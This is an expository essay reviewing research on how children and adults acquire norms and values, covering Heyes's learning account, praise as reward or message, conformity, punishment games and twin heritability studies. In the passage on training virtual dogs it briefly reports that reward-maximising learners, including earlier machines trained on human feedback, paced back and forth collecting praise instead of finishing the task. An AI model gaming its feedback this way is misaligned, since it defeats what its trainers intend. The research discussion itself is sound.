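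Before choosing, some of the children heard an adult describe sharing, or keeping everything, as the right thing to do. These messages, which House and colleagues call norm primes, had little effect on younger children's choices. Children became more responsive to them in middle childhood, in much the same way in all eight societies. At about the same age, their sharing began to resemble that of the adults around them. House and colleagues conclude that a universal psychology for responding to norms produces diverse behaviour because the norms themselves differ from place to place.

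The common timetable fits an innate mechanism that matures in middle childhood, but it would also fit one that children everywhere learn at about that age, after several years of conversation about who deserves what. The study is better evidence on whether sharing is learned or innate than on whether the mechanism is.

Experiments on protest involve much younger children. Typically, an adult does something with an unfamiliar object while a child watches, and a puppet then does it differently. Many three-year-olds object, with remarks such as "No, it does not go like this!", and some children object at 18 months. In one version, three-year-olds protested even though they had seen the adult act only once, with no sign that this was the usual or correct way.

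Defenders of innate machinery can use this finding to make a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Seeing one person move one object once gives a child no evidence of a rule, so the assumption that there is one must come from the child. Chudek and Henrich's account also predicts this assumption, because a child who wrongly assumes a rule loses less than one who overlooks a real one.

Heyes thinks the children may have no rule in mind. They have just seen the object move one way, and they dislike the surprise when it moves another. Adults have often rewarded them for copying, so the puppet's mistake may also seem to threaten a reward. They have also learned that saying "No!" and "must" makes other people change what they are doing. She proposes two tests. Researchers could make the puppet's action just as familiar as the adult's, which should weaken the protests if familiarity explains them. They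 could also reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what adults do. If Heyes is right, these children should then protest when the puppet copies the adult correctly. Children with an innate mechanism for detecting rules should be hard to retrain this way.

### Heyes's account of how children learn to think about norms

Heyes avoids defining norms as rules because whether people have rules in their heads is part of what a theory should try to discover. She starts from three kinds of behaviour: complying, enforcing, and commenting on what people ought to do. Young children, and to some extent other animals, comply and enforce through processes that also serve quite different purposes.

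Reward explains much of children's early compliance with norms. Victorian children may have learned to stand when an adult came in because adults smiled at them when they did. With repetition, standing up would have become a habit, or even pleasant in itself. Enforcing norms can be even simpler, because a child can do it without intending to. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and become tense when something unexpected happens, so a child will be friendlier to someone who behaves in the usual way, which rewards that person for conforming.

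The explicit part comes later, mostly in middle childhood. A girl who used to share because sharing made people smile begins to understand that they expect it, and that this is why they smile or scold. She then learns from other people's talk the concepts of duty and permission, and a way to interpret her feelings. The vague unease she felt when she failed to help becomes guilt. Heyes calls the resulting way of thinking a cognitive gadget, meaning a specialised mental process that children build from other people's teaching and example. Reading is another such process. It is specialised, useful and feels automatic to adults, but writing is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading it.

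Heyes accepts that people evolved to attend more to faces and voices, to remember more and to care more about social rewards than their ancestors did. This is compatible with a modest version of Byrnes's Approval Reward. But she rejects the idea that people inherit a complex mechanism dedicated to norms.

Sripada and Stich's four reasons all look weaker from this point of view. Societies could all have norms because they all face problems of cooperation and have members who learn in similar ways. Societies also differ in how much norms matter. India and Japan, for example, have many strict norms and tolerate little deviance, while the Netherlands and Ukraine are looser. The importance of norms is weak evidence that a capacity for them is inherited, since reading is also important but is learned. Heyes argues that people can come to follow norms for their own sake because ordinary learning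 can make a behaviour rewarding in itself. That claim depends on evidence about whether social pressure changes what people want.

Early development is the reason most relevant to inheritance, but only if children know more than they could have learned. Children get a lot of information without formal lessons. Adults reveal their attitudes through casual remarks and the emotion they show. Western parents reading picture books with their children, for instance, talk more about fairness when explaining why members of one's own group deserve help than when explaining why outsiders do. In many societies infants also learn to share and help through play.

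Heyes adds evidence that she thinks counts directly against specialised machinery. A mechanism dedicated to what people *should* do ought to keep this separate from what they usually do, but people mix the two up. Children aged 4 to 13 who heard that most members of a group listened to a certain kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it was "not allowed". Adults who learned about "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, formed an idea of the normal length that blended how long most stagnars were with how long a good one should be. A nativist could reply that what most people do is usually a good guide to what they approve of, so evolution might well have produced a mechanism that uses it. Heyes thinks this reply needs independent evidence about when such mistakes would have been useful.

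Researchers also disagree about punishment. In laboratory games, people pay to punish cheats who have done them no harm, which looks like an urge that evolved to enforce norms. But outside the laboratory people seldom do this when nobody is watching, and players may be trying to impress the experimenter. Rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight, so enjoying aggression does not require norms. That enjoyment might explain why someone likes hurting a cheat, but it explains less well why people target cheats in particular.

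### Comparing what children hear with what they learn

Heyes proposes making the dispute testable by comparing the information in a child's surroundings with what the child comes to know. If a skill appears before the child has had enough information to learn it (poverty), genes probably supplied the rest. If the information was available (wealth), and children who get more of it develop the skill earlier or more fully, learning is the better explanation. The learning is cultural if the skill depends on what other people know and pass on. Researchers can make these comparisons between ages, individuals, societies or species.

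The comparisons so far mostly suggest that children have plenty of evidence from which to learn norms. At three, Chinese children favour people they have seen help others, while German children do so only at five. In Western samples, children whose parents use more words like "must" and "should" also use more of them. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, moral reasoning developed further in those whose parents and friends drew out their opinions in conversation. Explicit norms also depend partly on understanding other minds, and this understanding varies too. On Nguna, an island in Vanuatu, 38% of 12- to 14-year-olds failed a test of whether they understood that someone could hold a false belief. American children usually pass this test at four or five.

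A defender of Sripada and Stich can accept nearly all of this. Chomsky's followers think children inherit a mechanism for learning grammar, even though children need to hear a language to learn it and those who hear more of it learn more words. An inherited mechanism for learning norms would need input too. Parents who often say "should" also pass on genes that might make their children talkative or conscientious. Correlations like these show that conversation may matter, but not how children process it.

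Comparisons between species have a similar weakness. In *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, monkeys that watched the hill scene preferred neither character, while earlier studies found that chimpanzees and horses preferred a generous person to a selfish one. These mixed results give little reason to think that primates share a special moral sense, but they cannot show whether humans evolved one of their own.

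The most serious objection to Heyes is that a gadget this useful should have become innate long ago, through a process biologists call genetic assimilation. If children once learned entirely from others how to think about norms, any mutation that let them learn this with less help would have spread, and after enough generations they would have needed hardly any help.

Whether the mutation spreads depends on how well children learn to follow norms without it. Suppose that a serious breach of a norm reduces the number of children someone has by 20%, and that the mutation halves the risk of such a breach. If 10% of people would commit one without the mutation, it raises the average number of children by 0.05 × 20%, or 1%. If their elders teach them so well that only 2% would, the increase is 0.2%. If the mutation also reduced the average by 0.5% in some other way, perhaps by slowing growth,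 it would spread in the first population and disappear from the second.

Heyes makes the same point without numbers. She argues that cultural teaching may have been easy and reliable enough that genes had little to improve. She also looks at other kinds of learning that evolution has had time to shape, such as learning to fear. People learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers, which many psychologists took as evidence of a special fear-learning mechanism. In her reading of 50 years of research, snakes attract more attention, but the brain then learns about both in the same way, and the fear fades just as fast when nothing bad happens. Evolution seems to have changed what goes into the learning process but not the process itself. That is a reason to expect the same with norms, though fear is a much older problem and may have needed fewer new mechanisms.

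### What each view predicts

The three views overlap, since a child could inherit both a dislike of violence and an ability to learn norms such as table manners. They differ most in their predictions about children who grow up hearing little talk about right and wrong.

| | Some moral content is innate (Mikhail, Haidt) | Machinery for norms is innate (Sripada and Stich, Chudek and Henrich) | General-purpose learning builds normative thinking (Heyes) |
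|---|---|---|---|
| Age of onset | Some judgements appear before children could have learned them | Children look for rules early, whatever the rules are, on a similar timetable everywhere | Compliance and protest come early; reasoning about what people ought to do comes later and depends on conversation |
| Cultural variation | A few themes recur everywhere, with different emphases | Content varies widely, but children acquire and enforce it in the same way | Content varies, and so does the way people think about norms |
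| Children with unusual social input | They still condemn acts such as unprovoked hitting | They learn unusual norms, but by the normal process and at about the normal age | Their explicit reasoning about norms is late or different, even if they comply normally |

Deaf children whose hearing parents sign poorly would be one group to study. They see who gets smiles and scowls but miss much of what adults say about why. On Heyes's account, they should comply with norms and protest at surprises about as early as other children, but be slower to reason about what people expect and permit, and catch up after they join a community of fluent signers. If, before they had anyone to discuss rules with, they reasoned about unfamiliar ones as well as hearing children of the same age, that would be the poverty-of-the-stimulus evidence that Sripada and Stich's original case lacked.

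## Whether praise and criticism change what people want or only what they do

Smiles and scoldings change how children behave, but it is less clear whether they change what children want. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) imagine a student called Allen who writes short, clear sentences because his mentor praises them, though he doesn't like them himself. After he graduates, his mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing the same way.

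The praise could have affected Allen in three ways. He may have used short sentences only to please his mentor. He may have taken the praise as evidence that short sentences achieve something he already wanted, such as holding readers' attention. Or he may have come to value short sentences for their own sake.

| Effect of the praise | Nobody will see what he writes | The mentor stops reading for good | He learns that short sentences don't help readers |
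|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | He stops | He stops, perhaps slowly | He continues while the praise lasts |
| A new belief about what works | He continues if he still expects readers one day | He continues | He stops |
| A new end | He continues | He continues | He continues |

Most studies of praise and criticism are like those in the first two columns. If people keep doing something when no one is watching, they are less likely to be simply complying, though someone with Byrnes's Approval Reward might continue because he imagines the mentor being pleased. Only the test in the last column, a version of the devaluation test, distinguishes between people who have formed a new belief and people who have come to want something new for its own sake.

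### Approval as reinforcement

The simplest theory is that praise works like food and criticism like pain, so people repeat whatever brings praise. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives reasons evolution might have made approval rewarding. Learning from consequences is dangerous, since a child who tries a poisonous mushroom may die, whereas a scolding only upsets her. Consequences can also come too late to be informative. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame his technique, the seed or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can show disapproval while he is still sowing. Foragers who owned only what they could carry also depended heavily on their reputations.

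Learners also need some assurance that the person scolding them isn't trying to deceive them, so the argument works best for parents and others who share the learner's interests. And because "norm" here means only a regularity in behaviour, approval could spread norms without changing what anyone ultimately wants.

Castro, Castro-Nogueira and Toro propose in *Teaching and the origin of the normativity* (2024) that norms grew out of parents' approval and disapproval. Other apes imitate one another but don't seem to correct their young. A human parent who tells a child to keep quiet on a hunt is already applying a standard of correct behaviour, and the child may follow it long before understanding the reason for it.

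Castro and colleagues tested whether such teaching would have been useful by simulating populations of 100 agents, who could learn two helpful behaviours (A and C) and two harmful ones (B and D). The benefits of C were hard to notice, so an agent who tried it without guidance kept it with a probability of only 0.2. In one population, parents who had found C worthwhile approved when their children tried it, and those children always kept it. An agent's payoff, which determined its chance of having offspring, was

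100 + 4(A + C) − 4(B + D)

where each letter stands for how advanced a form of the behaviour the agent practised, from 0 to 5. With parental approval, A and C both reached 5 while B and D died out, for a payoff of 140. Without it, the average payoff was about 120, and nearly all of the difference came from C, which averaged only 0.39.

The simulation shows that approval would be useful if its effects lasted. It doesn't show that they last, because Castro and colleagues assumed that a child whose parent approved of a behaviour would keep it for life, which is what is in doubt in Allen's case.

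Evidence from social media suggests that approval changes what adults do. William Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People whose outraged tweets had attracted more likes and shares than usual expressed more outrage afterwards, though doubling the feedback went with a rise of only about 2–3% the next day. In experiments with 240 participants on a simulated network, feedback also affected what people posted. Likes made less difference in networks where outrage was already common, perhaps because users could see for themselves what was normal.

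Brady and colleagues measured how much outrage people expressed, not how much they felt. In a later study, they messaged Twitter users soon after the users had posted and asked how outraged they had been. Readers of the posts tended to think the users were angrier than the users said they were. Likes may therefore teach people to sound angry without making them care more about the injustice.

### Praise and blame as messages

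Ho and colleagues object that if praise were only a reward, its effects should wear off once it stops, as the estimate V did for the child whose parents stopped praising her for sharing. If praise is a message, she learns nothing new when it stops. She has learned from her father that sharing is worthwhile and has no reason to change her mind until she finds evidence against it. She may assume that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends. She may also infer that her father values sharing in itself and adopt that value. Only this second possibility, which Ho and colleagues call "reward update", would give her a new end.

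Praise and criticism can also teach more as messages than as rewards and punishments. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach a shiny knife on the kitchen counter, and his mother scolds him. The scolding punishes only climbing onto the chair, but if he understands that she is objecting to his plan, he can infer that he also shouldn't climb onto the counter or touch the knife.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which theory people rely on when they teach by having them train virtual dogs (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019). Each dog had to cross a garden of nine squares to reach a house in the far corner, keeping to a path along two sides and off the flower beds. After each step, the trainer could respond with anything from a mild electric shock to treats.

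Suppose an owner gives praise worth 0.5 for each step towards the house, ignores steps back, and gives a treat worth 1 when the dog goes in, which ends the game. A dog on the last square of the path could go in and get the treat. Or it could step back, step forward again for more praise, and repeat this indefinitely. If each step of delay reduces the worth of a reward by 10%, going back and forth is worth

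(0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.4

so a dog that only wants to maximise reward will never go in. The owner could prevent this with a scolding worth more than 0.26 for each step back. A dog that took the praise as a message would go straight in.

In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback with at least one loop that a dog could exploit. Sixteen tended to reward any step onto the path, even one that took the dog further from the house. In later experiments, 540 people each trained a single learner that responded to their feedback. Participants could teach every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only learners that treated feedback as evidence of what the trainer wanted went into the house consistently. Those that treated feedback as a reward paced up and down the path collecting praise.

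Simulated trainers could teach these reward learners by punishing steps back and rewarding mainly the final step. But the human trainers did not reduce their praise more for learners that were exploiting it. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy who had to keep off a white carpet. Ho and colleagues' 2017 paper describes the same problem in earlier research on machines that learn from human feedback. Some of those machines also lost what they had learned when satisfied trainers stopped giving feedback.

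People might give praise like this because they mean it as a message, or because they are bad at designing incentives. A father who gives his daughter a sweet for each toy she puts away may intend it purely as a bribe and not foresee that she could tip the toys out to earn more. Participants gradually reduced their praise for a dog that performed perfectly for seven days, which would make sense whether they were weaning it off rewards or had nothing more to tell it. The learners were also virtual, so the experiments show how people give praise but not how real children respond to it.

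Ho and colleagues cite research in which people reacted badly to praise, and well to criticism, from a teacher who they believed already knew their ability. Praise for an easy task can suggest that the teacher expects little. These reactions would be hard to explain if praise were simply a pleasant stimulus. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found, in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. That result concerns only what people expect to work, and even a message that works may change what people believe is good but not what they want.

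### When the praise stops

Ho and colleagues' 2017 paper also reviews studies of whether children continue a behaviour after adults stop rewarding it. In one, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, they still ate more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. In another, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give some of their winnings to an unknown child, and still acted on the lesson two weeks later. Four- and five-year-olds also followed their mothers' rules about toys when their mothers were absent, much more than two- and three-year-olds did.

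These studies count against simple compliance, but not decisively. The boys may have expected the researchers to find out what they gave. They also had few chances to donate during the two weeks, so any expectation of reward they had learned would have barely changed. The vegetable study lasted longer and comes closer to showing a change in what children like. But rewarded children may have tasted the vegetable more often, and repeated tasting can make people like a food without adopting anyone else's values.

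The studies of mothers also found that children didn't internalise rules if they needed constant reward and punishment to follow them, and that mild, occasional feedback went with more internalisation. Ho and colleagues suggest that children treat this kind of feedback as a message. But children who are already cooperative need less correction, which would produce the same correlation. Rats, too, often persist longer if they were previously rewarded only some of the time, so the finding doesn't rule out ordinary reinforcement.

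Rewards can even make people want something less. Ho and colleagues (2019) cite research in which people lost interest in activities they had enjoyed if they saw a reward as an attempt to control them. Rewards that showed them they were doing well increased their interest. An adult's apparent reason for giving a reward may therefore matter more than its size.

### Other people's ratings and the brain

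People can say they like something just to fit in, so several researchers have looked for changes in the brain's response to reward. Vasily Klucharev and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, scanned about two dozen women while they rated faces and then saw ratings supposedly from other people. When the women rated the faces again, their ratings moved towards the group's. Disagreeing with the group also reduced activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, much as missing an expected reward does.

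In *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* (2010), Daniel Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues told 28 people what two music experts thought of certain songs. The ventral striatum responded more when the experts agreed with a participant's choice, and the experts' opinions also affected its response when participants won a song. In *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value* (2011), Jamil Zaki and colleagues scanned 14 men as they rated women's faces for a second time, after learning how their peers had supposedly rated each face. Brain regions involved in reward responded more to faces that peers had supposedly rated higher than the participant had.

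Klucharev's result suggests that disagreement feels bad, which would give people a reason to conform even if their tastes stayed the same. Zaki's result is closer to a change in taste, because the men's brains were responding to the faces themselves. But a face could also have reminded the men of their peers' opinion, and the brain regions involved respond to agreement as well as to attractive faces.

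Later studies give reasons for caution. People who rate a face unusually high tend to rate it lower the second time, whatever others think. The group's rating will often be lower too, so this drift towards the average can look like conformity. Rongjun Yu and Li Chen (2015) repeated the face-rating task with 13 students and found no conformity after correcting for the drift, though their sample was too small to rule it out. Yi Huang and colleagues (2014) did find conformity one and three days after people saw a group's ratings, but not after seven. Keise Izuma and Ralph Adolphs (2013) reported that people's preferences moved towards those of a group they liked and away from those of a group they disliked, and that some of these effects lasted for months.

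### Paying to punish strangers

Anonymous games test whether people will pay to enforce a norm when they have nothing to gain. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) divided 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Each unit that a student put into a common pot paid 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 units but the contributor got back only 0.4. Students could then pay to fine others, and each unit they spent took three units from the person fined.

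The groups changed every round so that no two students met twice. A punisher therefore could not benefit if the person she punished behaved better afterwards. Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once, and they mostly punished people who had contributed less than average.

Some researchers take this as evidence that people have internalised norms of cooperation and enforce them for their own sake. Others think people bring habits to the laboratory from ordinary life, where they often meet the same person again. The students may also have wanted revenge, since those who contributed little had cost them money. Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2007) found that people whom an offender had not harmed spent less on punishing the offender when the experimenters couldn't tell what each person had done. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) found that many people contribute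 to a common pot even when they know the other players are computers, so some generosity in these games may come from misunderstanding the rules.

David Masclet and colleagues (2003) compared fines with points that expressed disapproval but cost the recipient nothing. At first, both raised contributions by about the same amount, which fits the idea that punishment works by sending a message. Over time, fines led to higher contributions than points did, so incentives evidently mattered too. If disapproval had led most players to value contributing for its own sake, the fines should have added less.

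### Beliefs that change feelings directly

In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, Carruthers proposes a faster way for people to acquire values. When someone comes to believe that a thing is good, it immediately starts to feel somewhat good, even if no reward follows. For example, people enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive, and brain regions involved in reward also respond more.

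Carruthers thinks this ability evolved because our ancestors lived in tribes of about 1,000 adults who largely shared the same tastes and norms. Anyone who stood out risked ridicule or exclusion, so it helped to pick up the tribe's values faster than conditioning allows. In one experiment he cites, telling children that one invented group was good and another bad changed their attitudes on an indirect test, but repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not.

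Carruthers also points to cases where the effect seems to have no use. Researchers told people that they had unconsciously chosen Paris over another holiday destination, when they had only seen flashes on a screen. The participants then rated Paris more highly. Carruthers suggests they inferred from their supposed choice that Paris must be better, and that this belief changed how they felt about it. Placebos similarly relieve pain because people expect them to. He argues these effects are probably by-products of a general mechanism that evolved for learning the tribe's values.

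Applied to norms, the idea is that an act starts to feel bad as soon as a child believes it is forbidden, and other people's disapproval then strengthens the feeling. In the sharing calculation, the belief would raise r, the reward itself, and not just the child's estimate of it. She might find sharing worth 0.3 the first time she tried it, even if nobody praised her.

Carruthers calls his argument speculative, and the step to norms is its weakest part. He cites no experiment in which learning a norm changed how an act felt. He infers this effect because children seem to acquire norms too quickly for conditioning to explain, a claim Heyes would dispute. People can also know that their group forbids something without believing it is bad. Most of the Saudi men who overestimated opposition to women working did not oppose it themselves. Carruthers could reply that these men never came to believe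 it was wrong, but then he would need to explain why people accept some of their group's norms and not others.

Even if a belief changes a feeling, the feeling might last only as long as the belief. Carruthers cites evidence that a single short story about an unfamiliar group can create attitudes that survive many rounds of contrary conditioning. But such conditioning is different from convincing people that the story was false. A better test would be to teach children that a harmless act was wrong, convince them months later that it wasn't, and then see whether they still avoided it in private. None of the studies of praise, conformity or punishment described here included such a correction. The vegetable study makes it plausible that social rewards can lead to lasting new tastes, but the evidence that praise and criticism create moral ends is still weak.

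## Why people in the same society differ: parents, peers and genes

If parents' praise and criticism shaped what their children value, children who grew up together should have more similar values than their genes alone would give them. Twin studies mostly find that genes account for a moderate share of the differences between people's values, and that growing up in the same home accounts for very little. These findings are the most serious empirical challenge to the simple version of the hypothesis, in which children get their values mainly from their parents.

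### How twin studies work

Identical twins have essentially the same genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

Researchers use this to divide the differences between people into three parts. Heritability (h²) is the share that comes from genetic differences. The shared environment (c²) is whatever else makes twins alike, including their parents, their school and any friends they have in common. The rest (e²) is everything that makes identical twins differ, from separate friends to a carelessly ticked box on the questionnaire. If rMZ is the correlation between identical twins and rDZ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

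rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

and solving these gives

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

Suppose identical twins' ratings of how much they value tradition correlate at 0.50, and fraternal twins' ratings at 0.27. Heritability is 2 × (0.50 − 0.27) = 0.46, and the shared environment accounts for (2 × 0.27) − 0.50 = 0.04. The remaining half of the variation, e², comes from error or from things that differ even between identical twins in the same home.

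The formulas depend on several assumptions:

- People treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins, at least in ways that affect their values. If more similar treatment had added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the true figures would be 0.36 for genes and 0.09 for the shared environment.
- Couples don't choose each other for the trait. If traditional people marry each other, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. If they shared 54%, the true figures would be 0.50 and 0.
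- The effects of genes add up. If a value depends on a particular combination of genes, fraternal twins will seldom both have it, and c² can come out negative.
- Genes and homes are unrelated. In fact, traditional parents may give their children both genes that incline them to tradition and a traditional home. The formulas put this overlap in c².
- Twins are like everyone else.

### Personal values

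Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of personal values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment generally mattered less. That range is skewed upward because it leaves out nonsignificant estimates, and small effects are the most likely to miss significance.

Studies that include the twins' parents can relax some of the assumptions. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, surveyed 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. Everyone read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to be in charge and tell others what to do, and rated how similar they themselves were to each person. The table gives the share of the differences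 between children that each source explained.

| Value | Genes | Parents, apart from genes | Overlap of genes and home | Other surroundings that twins share | Everything else, including error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 40% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 57% |
| Conformity | 27% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 62% |
| Security | 0% | 4% | 0% | 11% | 85% |
| Power | 21% | 3% | 5% | 13% | 58% |
| Achievement | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
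| Pleasure | 12% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Excitement | 23% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 68% |
| Independence | 39% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 56% |
| Average | 26% | 1% | 1% | 7% | 65% |

Correcting for measurement error raises the average for genes to 37% and lowers the last column to 50%, but the parents' share stays at 1%.

The estimates for individual values are rough. For achievement, identical twins correlated at 0.49 and same-sex fraternal twins at 0.04. The simple formulas convert these correlations to a heritability of 0.90 and a shared environment effect of −0.41, which is impossible. Kandler and colleagues attribute this to combinations of genes, but there were only 132 same-sex fraternal pairs, and opposite-sex pairs correlated at 0.20. The families were also all broadly middle class, which may have limited how much differences between homes could explain differences between children.

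Parents may also teach values that they don't hold themselves. An ambitious father may want his twins to be kind, and comparing his values with theirs would not reveal his influence. But if he taught both twins equally well, they would resemble each other, and his influence would be counted among the other surroundings that twins share. That column averages only 7%, so this kind of teaching can explain only a little of the differences between people either way.

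Studies of other groups give similar estimates of genetic influence. In *Values in middle childhood*, which covered 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, genes accounted for 29% of the differences in concern for others, 47% in self-interest and 31% in attachment to order and tradition. *Phenotypic genetic and environmental properties of the portrait values questionnaire* reports a 1992 study of work values in twins who grew up apart, so a shared home can't explain their similarities. In that study, heritability ranged from 18% for altruism to 56% for achievement.

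### Religion and politics

Parents seem to matter more for religion, at least while their children live with them. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins (average age 33) how religious they were and had been as children. The shared environment accounted for 56% of the differences in childhood religiousness, and genes for 12%. By adulthood, the shared environment accounted for 18% and genes for 44%. The men's memories may have been inaccurate, and brothers may remember a devout childhood in the same way because they went to the same church.

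Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in political attitudes. In their study, genes had hardly any influence on whether adolescents were liberal or conservative, but a substantial influence after the age of 21.

This is what we would expect if parents mostly obtained compliance. Twin boys go to church because their parents take them. Once they leave home, each does what suits him, and the same things tend to suit identical twins. But some parental influence does seem to last. Adoption studies are a good way to look for it because adoptive parents don't pass on genes to their children. Amy Abrahamson and colleagues (2002) found that when the children were 12 to 15, family members had similar religious attitudes almost entirely because of their shared environment. Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by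 then over 30. Parents had influenced most of the political attitudes in the study by means other than genes, political orientation and egalitarianism most of all.

Authoritarianism is another exception. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, used data from 1,440 German twin families. They measured authoritarianism by agreement with statements such as that the keys to the good life are "obedience, discipline, and virtue". Parents passed on this agreement through the home as well as through genes, and the overlap between the two accounted for about 17% of the differences between people after correction for error. The home had a negligible influence on the belief that some groups should dominate others. Perhaps families tolerate disagreement about other groups more easily than disagreement about whether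 children should obey.

In this study, surroundings that only the twins shared made no detectable difference to authoritarianism at 15, but they did at 21 and 27. This doesn't fit the idea that the home's influence fades as children grow up. Kandler and colleagues suggest that twins talk more about politics as they get older, and influence each other or have the same friends. But they measured authoritarianism with only four questions. Each age group also came from a different generation, so the difference may have nothing to do with age.

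### Friends and chosen company

The psychologist Judith Rich Harris argued in the 1990s that children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from other children. The children of immigrants, for example, usually end up with their friends' accent rather than their parents'. This fits Byrnes's example of 13-year-olds who copy 17-year-olds.

Friends could explain some of what parents do not, but how much depends on whether twins share them. If twins have the same group of friends, the group's influence makes them more alike and counts toward c², which is usually small. Only friends who influence one twin more than the other can help explain the large remainder. None of the twin studies of values described here measured friends directly, so this is still a guess. Researchers could test it by studying twins whom schools randomly placed in separate classes, or similarly, randomly assigned roommates.

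People also choose their company, and genes affect the choice. Suppose a woman has a good voice, joins a church choir and comes to share the other singers' faith. Her identical twin has the same voice and is likely to do the same. If her twin were fraternal, that twin might well sing badly and join a football team instead. Researchers comparing many such pairs would correctly conclude that faith is heritable, even though all the twins learned their beliefs from the people around them. High heritability is compatible with a lot of social learning, but it does count against the idea that children absorb whatever is around them.

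### What heritability leaves out

Twin studies measure differences between people, so they do not detect a value that everyone learns. Suppose a religious revival raises every person's rating of piety by three points. The correlations between twins stay the same, and so do h² and c², even though culture has changed what the whole population values.

The German twins may illustrate this. On a scale from 1 to 6, the children rated benevolence about 4.8 on average and power about 2.4, and their mothers' averages were similar. Kandler and colleagues suggest that parents succeed in teaching which values should come first, because a society works better when its members rank kindness above power. But people might also be born with this ranking. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by studying differences within one population, and comparing societies is a better way to try.

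Heritability also does not show whether a value is innate. Genes give people two legs, but most differences in how many legs people have come from accidents and surgery. Similarly, if Mikhail is right that everyone inherits a norm against intentional harm, the heritability of that norm could be close to zero. And a heritability of 40% for benevolence does not show that anyone is born valuing it.

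Heritability also changes with the culture. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, 2022) uses the example of skin cancer. In a very sunny country without sunscreen, genes for pale skin make a large difference to who gets the disease. Once sunscreen spreads, those genes matter less and heritability falls. Tanning salons would raise it. Strict parents might lower the heritability of churchgoing in a similar way, because children who have to go to church will go whether or not their genes incline them to.

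Culture can also raise heritability by making people's surroundings more alike. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance to how much people value obedience, and differences in upbringing and experience contribute 6. Heritability is 4/10, or 40%. Now suppose every school starts to teach obedience in the same way, and the 6 units shrink to 2. Heritability rises to 4/6, or 67%, even though genes have no more effect than before and teaching has become more effective.

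In their published comment *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, Waring, Wood and Xue (2021) hypothesize that the first effect predominates in the long run and that cultural adaptation is taking over from genetic adaptation. Even the predictions about skin cancer were untested as far as Uchiyama and colleagues knew. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that figures from Germany or Israel hold in other places or centuries, but it is no reason to think that German parents have more influence than the German data suggest.

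### When people stop changing

If people keep learning values from those around them, adults' answers to survey questions should drift as their circumstances change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this with interviews in which American adults answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. They compared two models of a person's answer y at interview t:

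Active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Settled dispositions: y(t) = u + v(t)

Here v stands for new influences, such as a news story or a misread question, and u is the person's fixed tendency. In the first model, each influence lasts because the next answer starts from the previous one, so the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. In the second model, influences wear off, so the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

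Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change in people's answers for 75 of the 183 questions and scales, and only a little for most of the others. When asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of 18 as the number who showed lasting change. That is probably too low, since the 129 would include some people who had really changed their minds. If everyone who had really changed their mind kept the new answer, and half of the others repeated theirs by chance, then 37 people had changed their minds (37 + 220/2 = 147), which is still under 2% of the sample.

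People's answers looked even more settled under a different method. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed each question separately for each group of respondents, giving 536 sets of answers. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%. The updating model fitted better in every group for only three questions, none of them about values: whether people read a newspaper, had a gun at home and went to bars.

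Four years is a short time to detect change in a person. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six much longer surveys from five countries, with 428 measures, and found strong evidence that adults change lastingly, though the changes are small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 questions, likewise finds that change is common but generally small.

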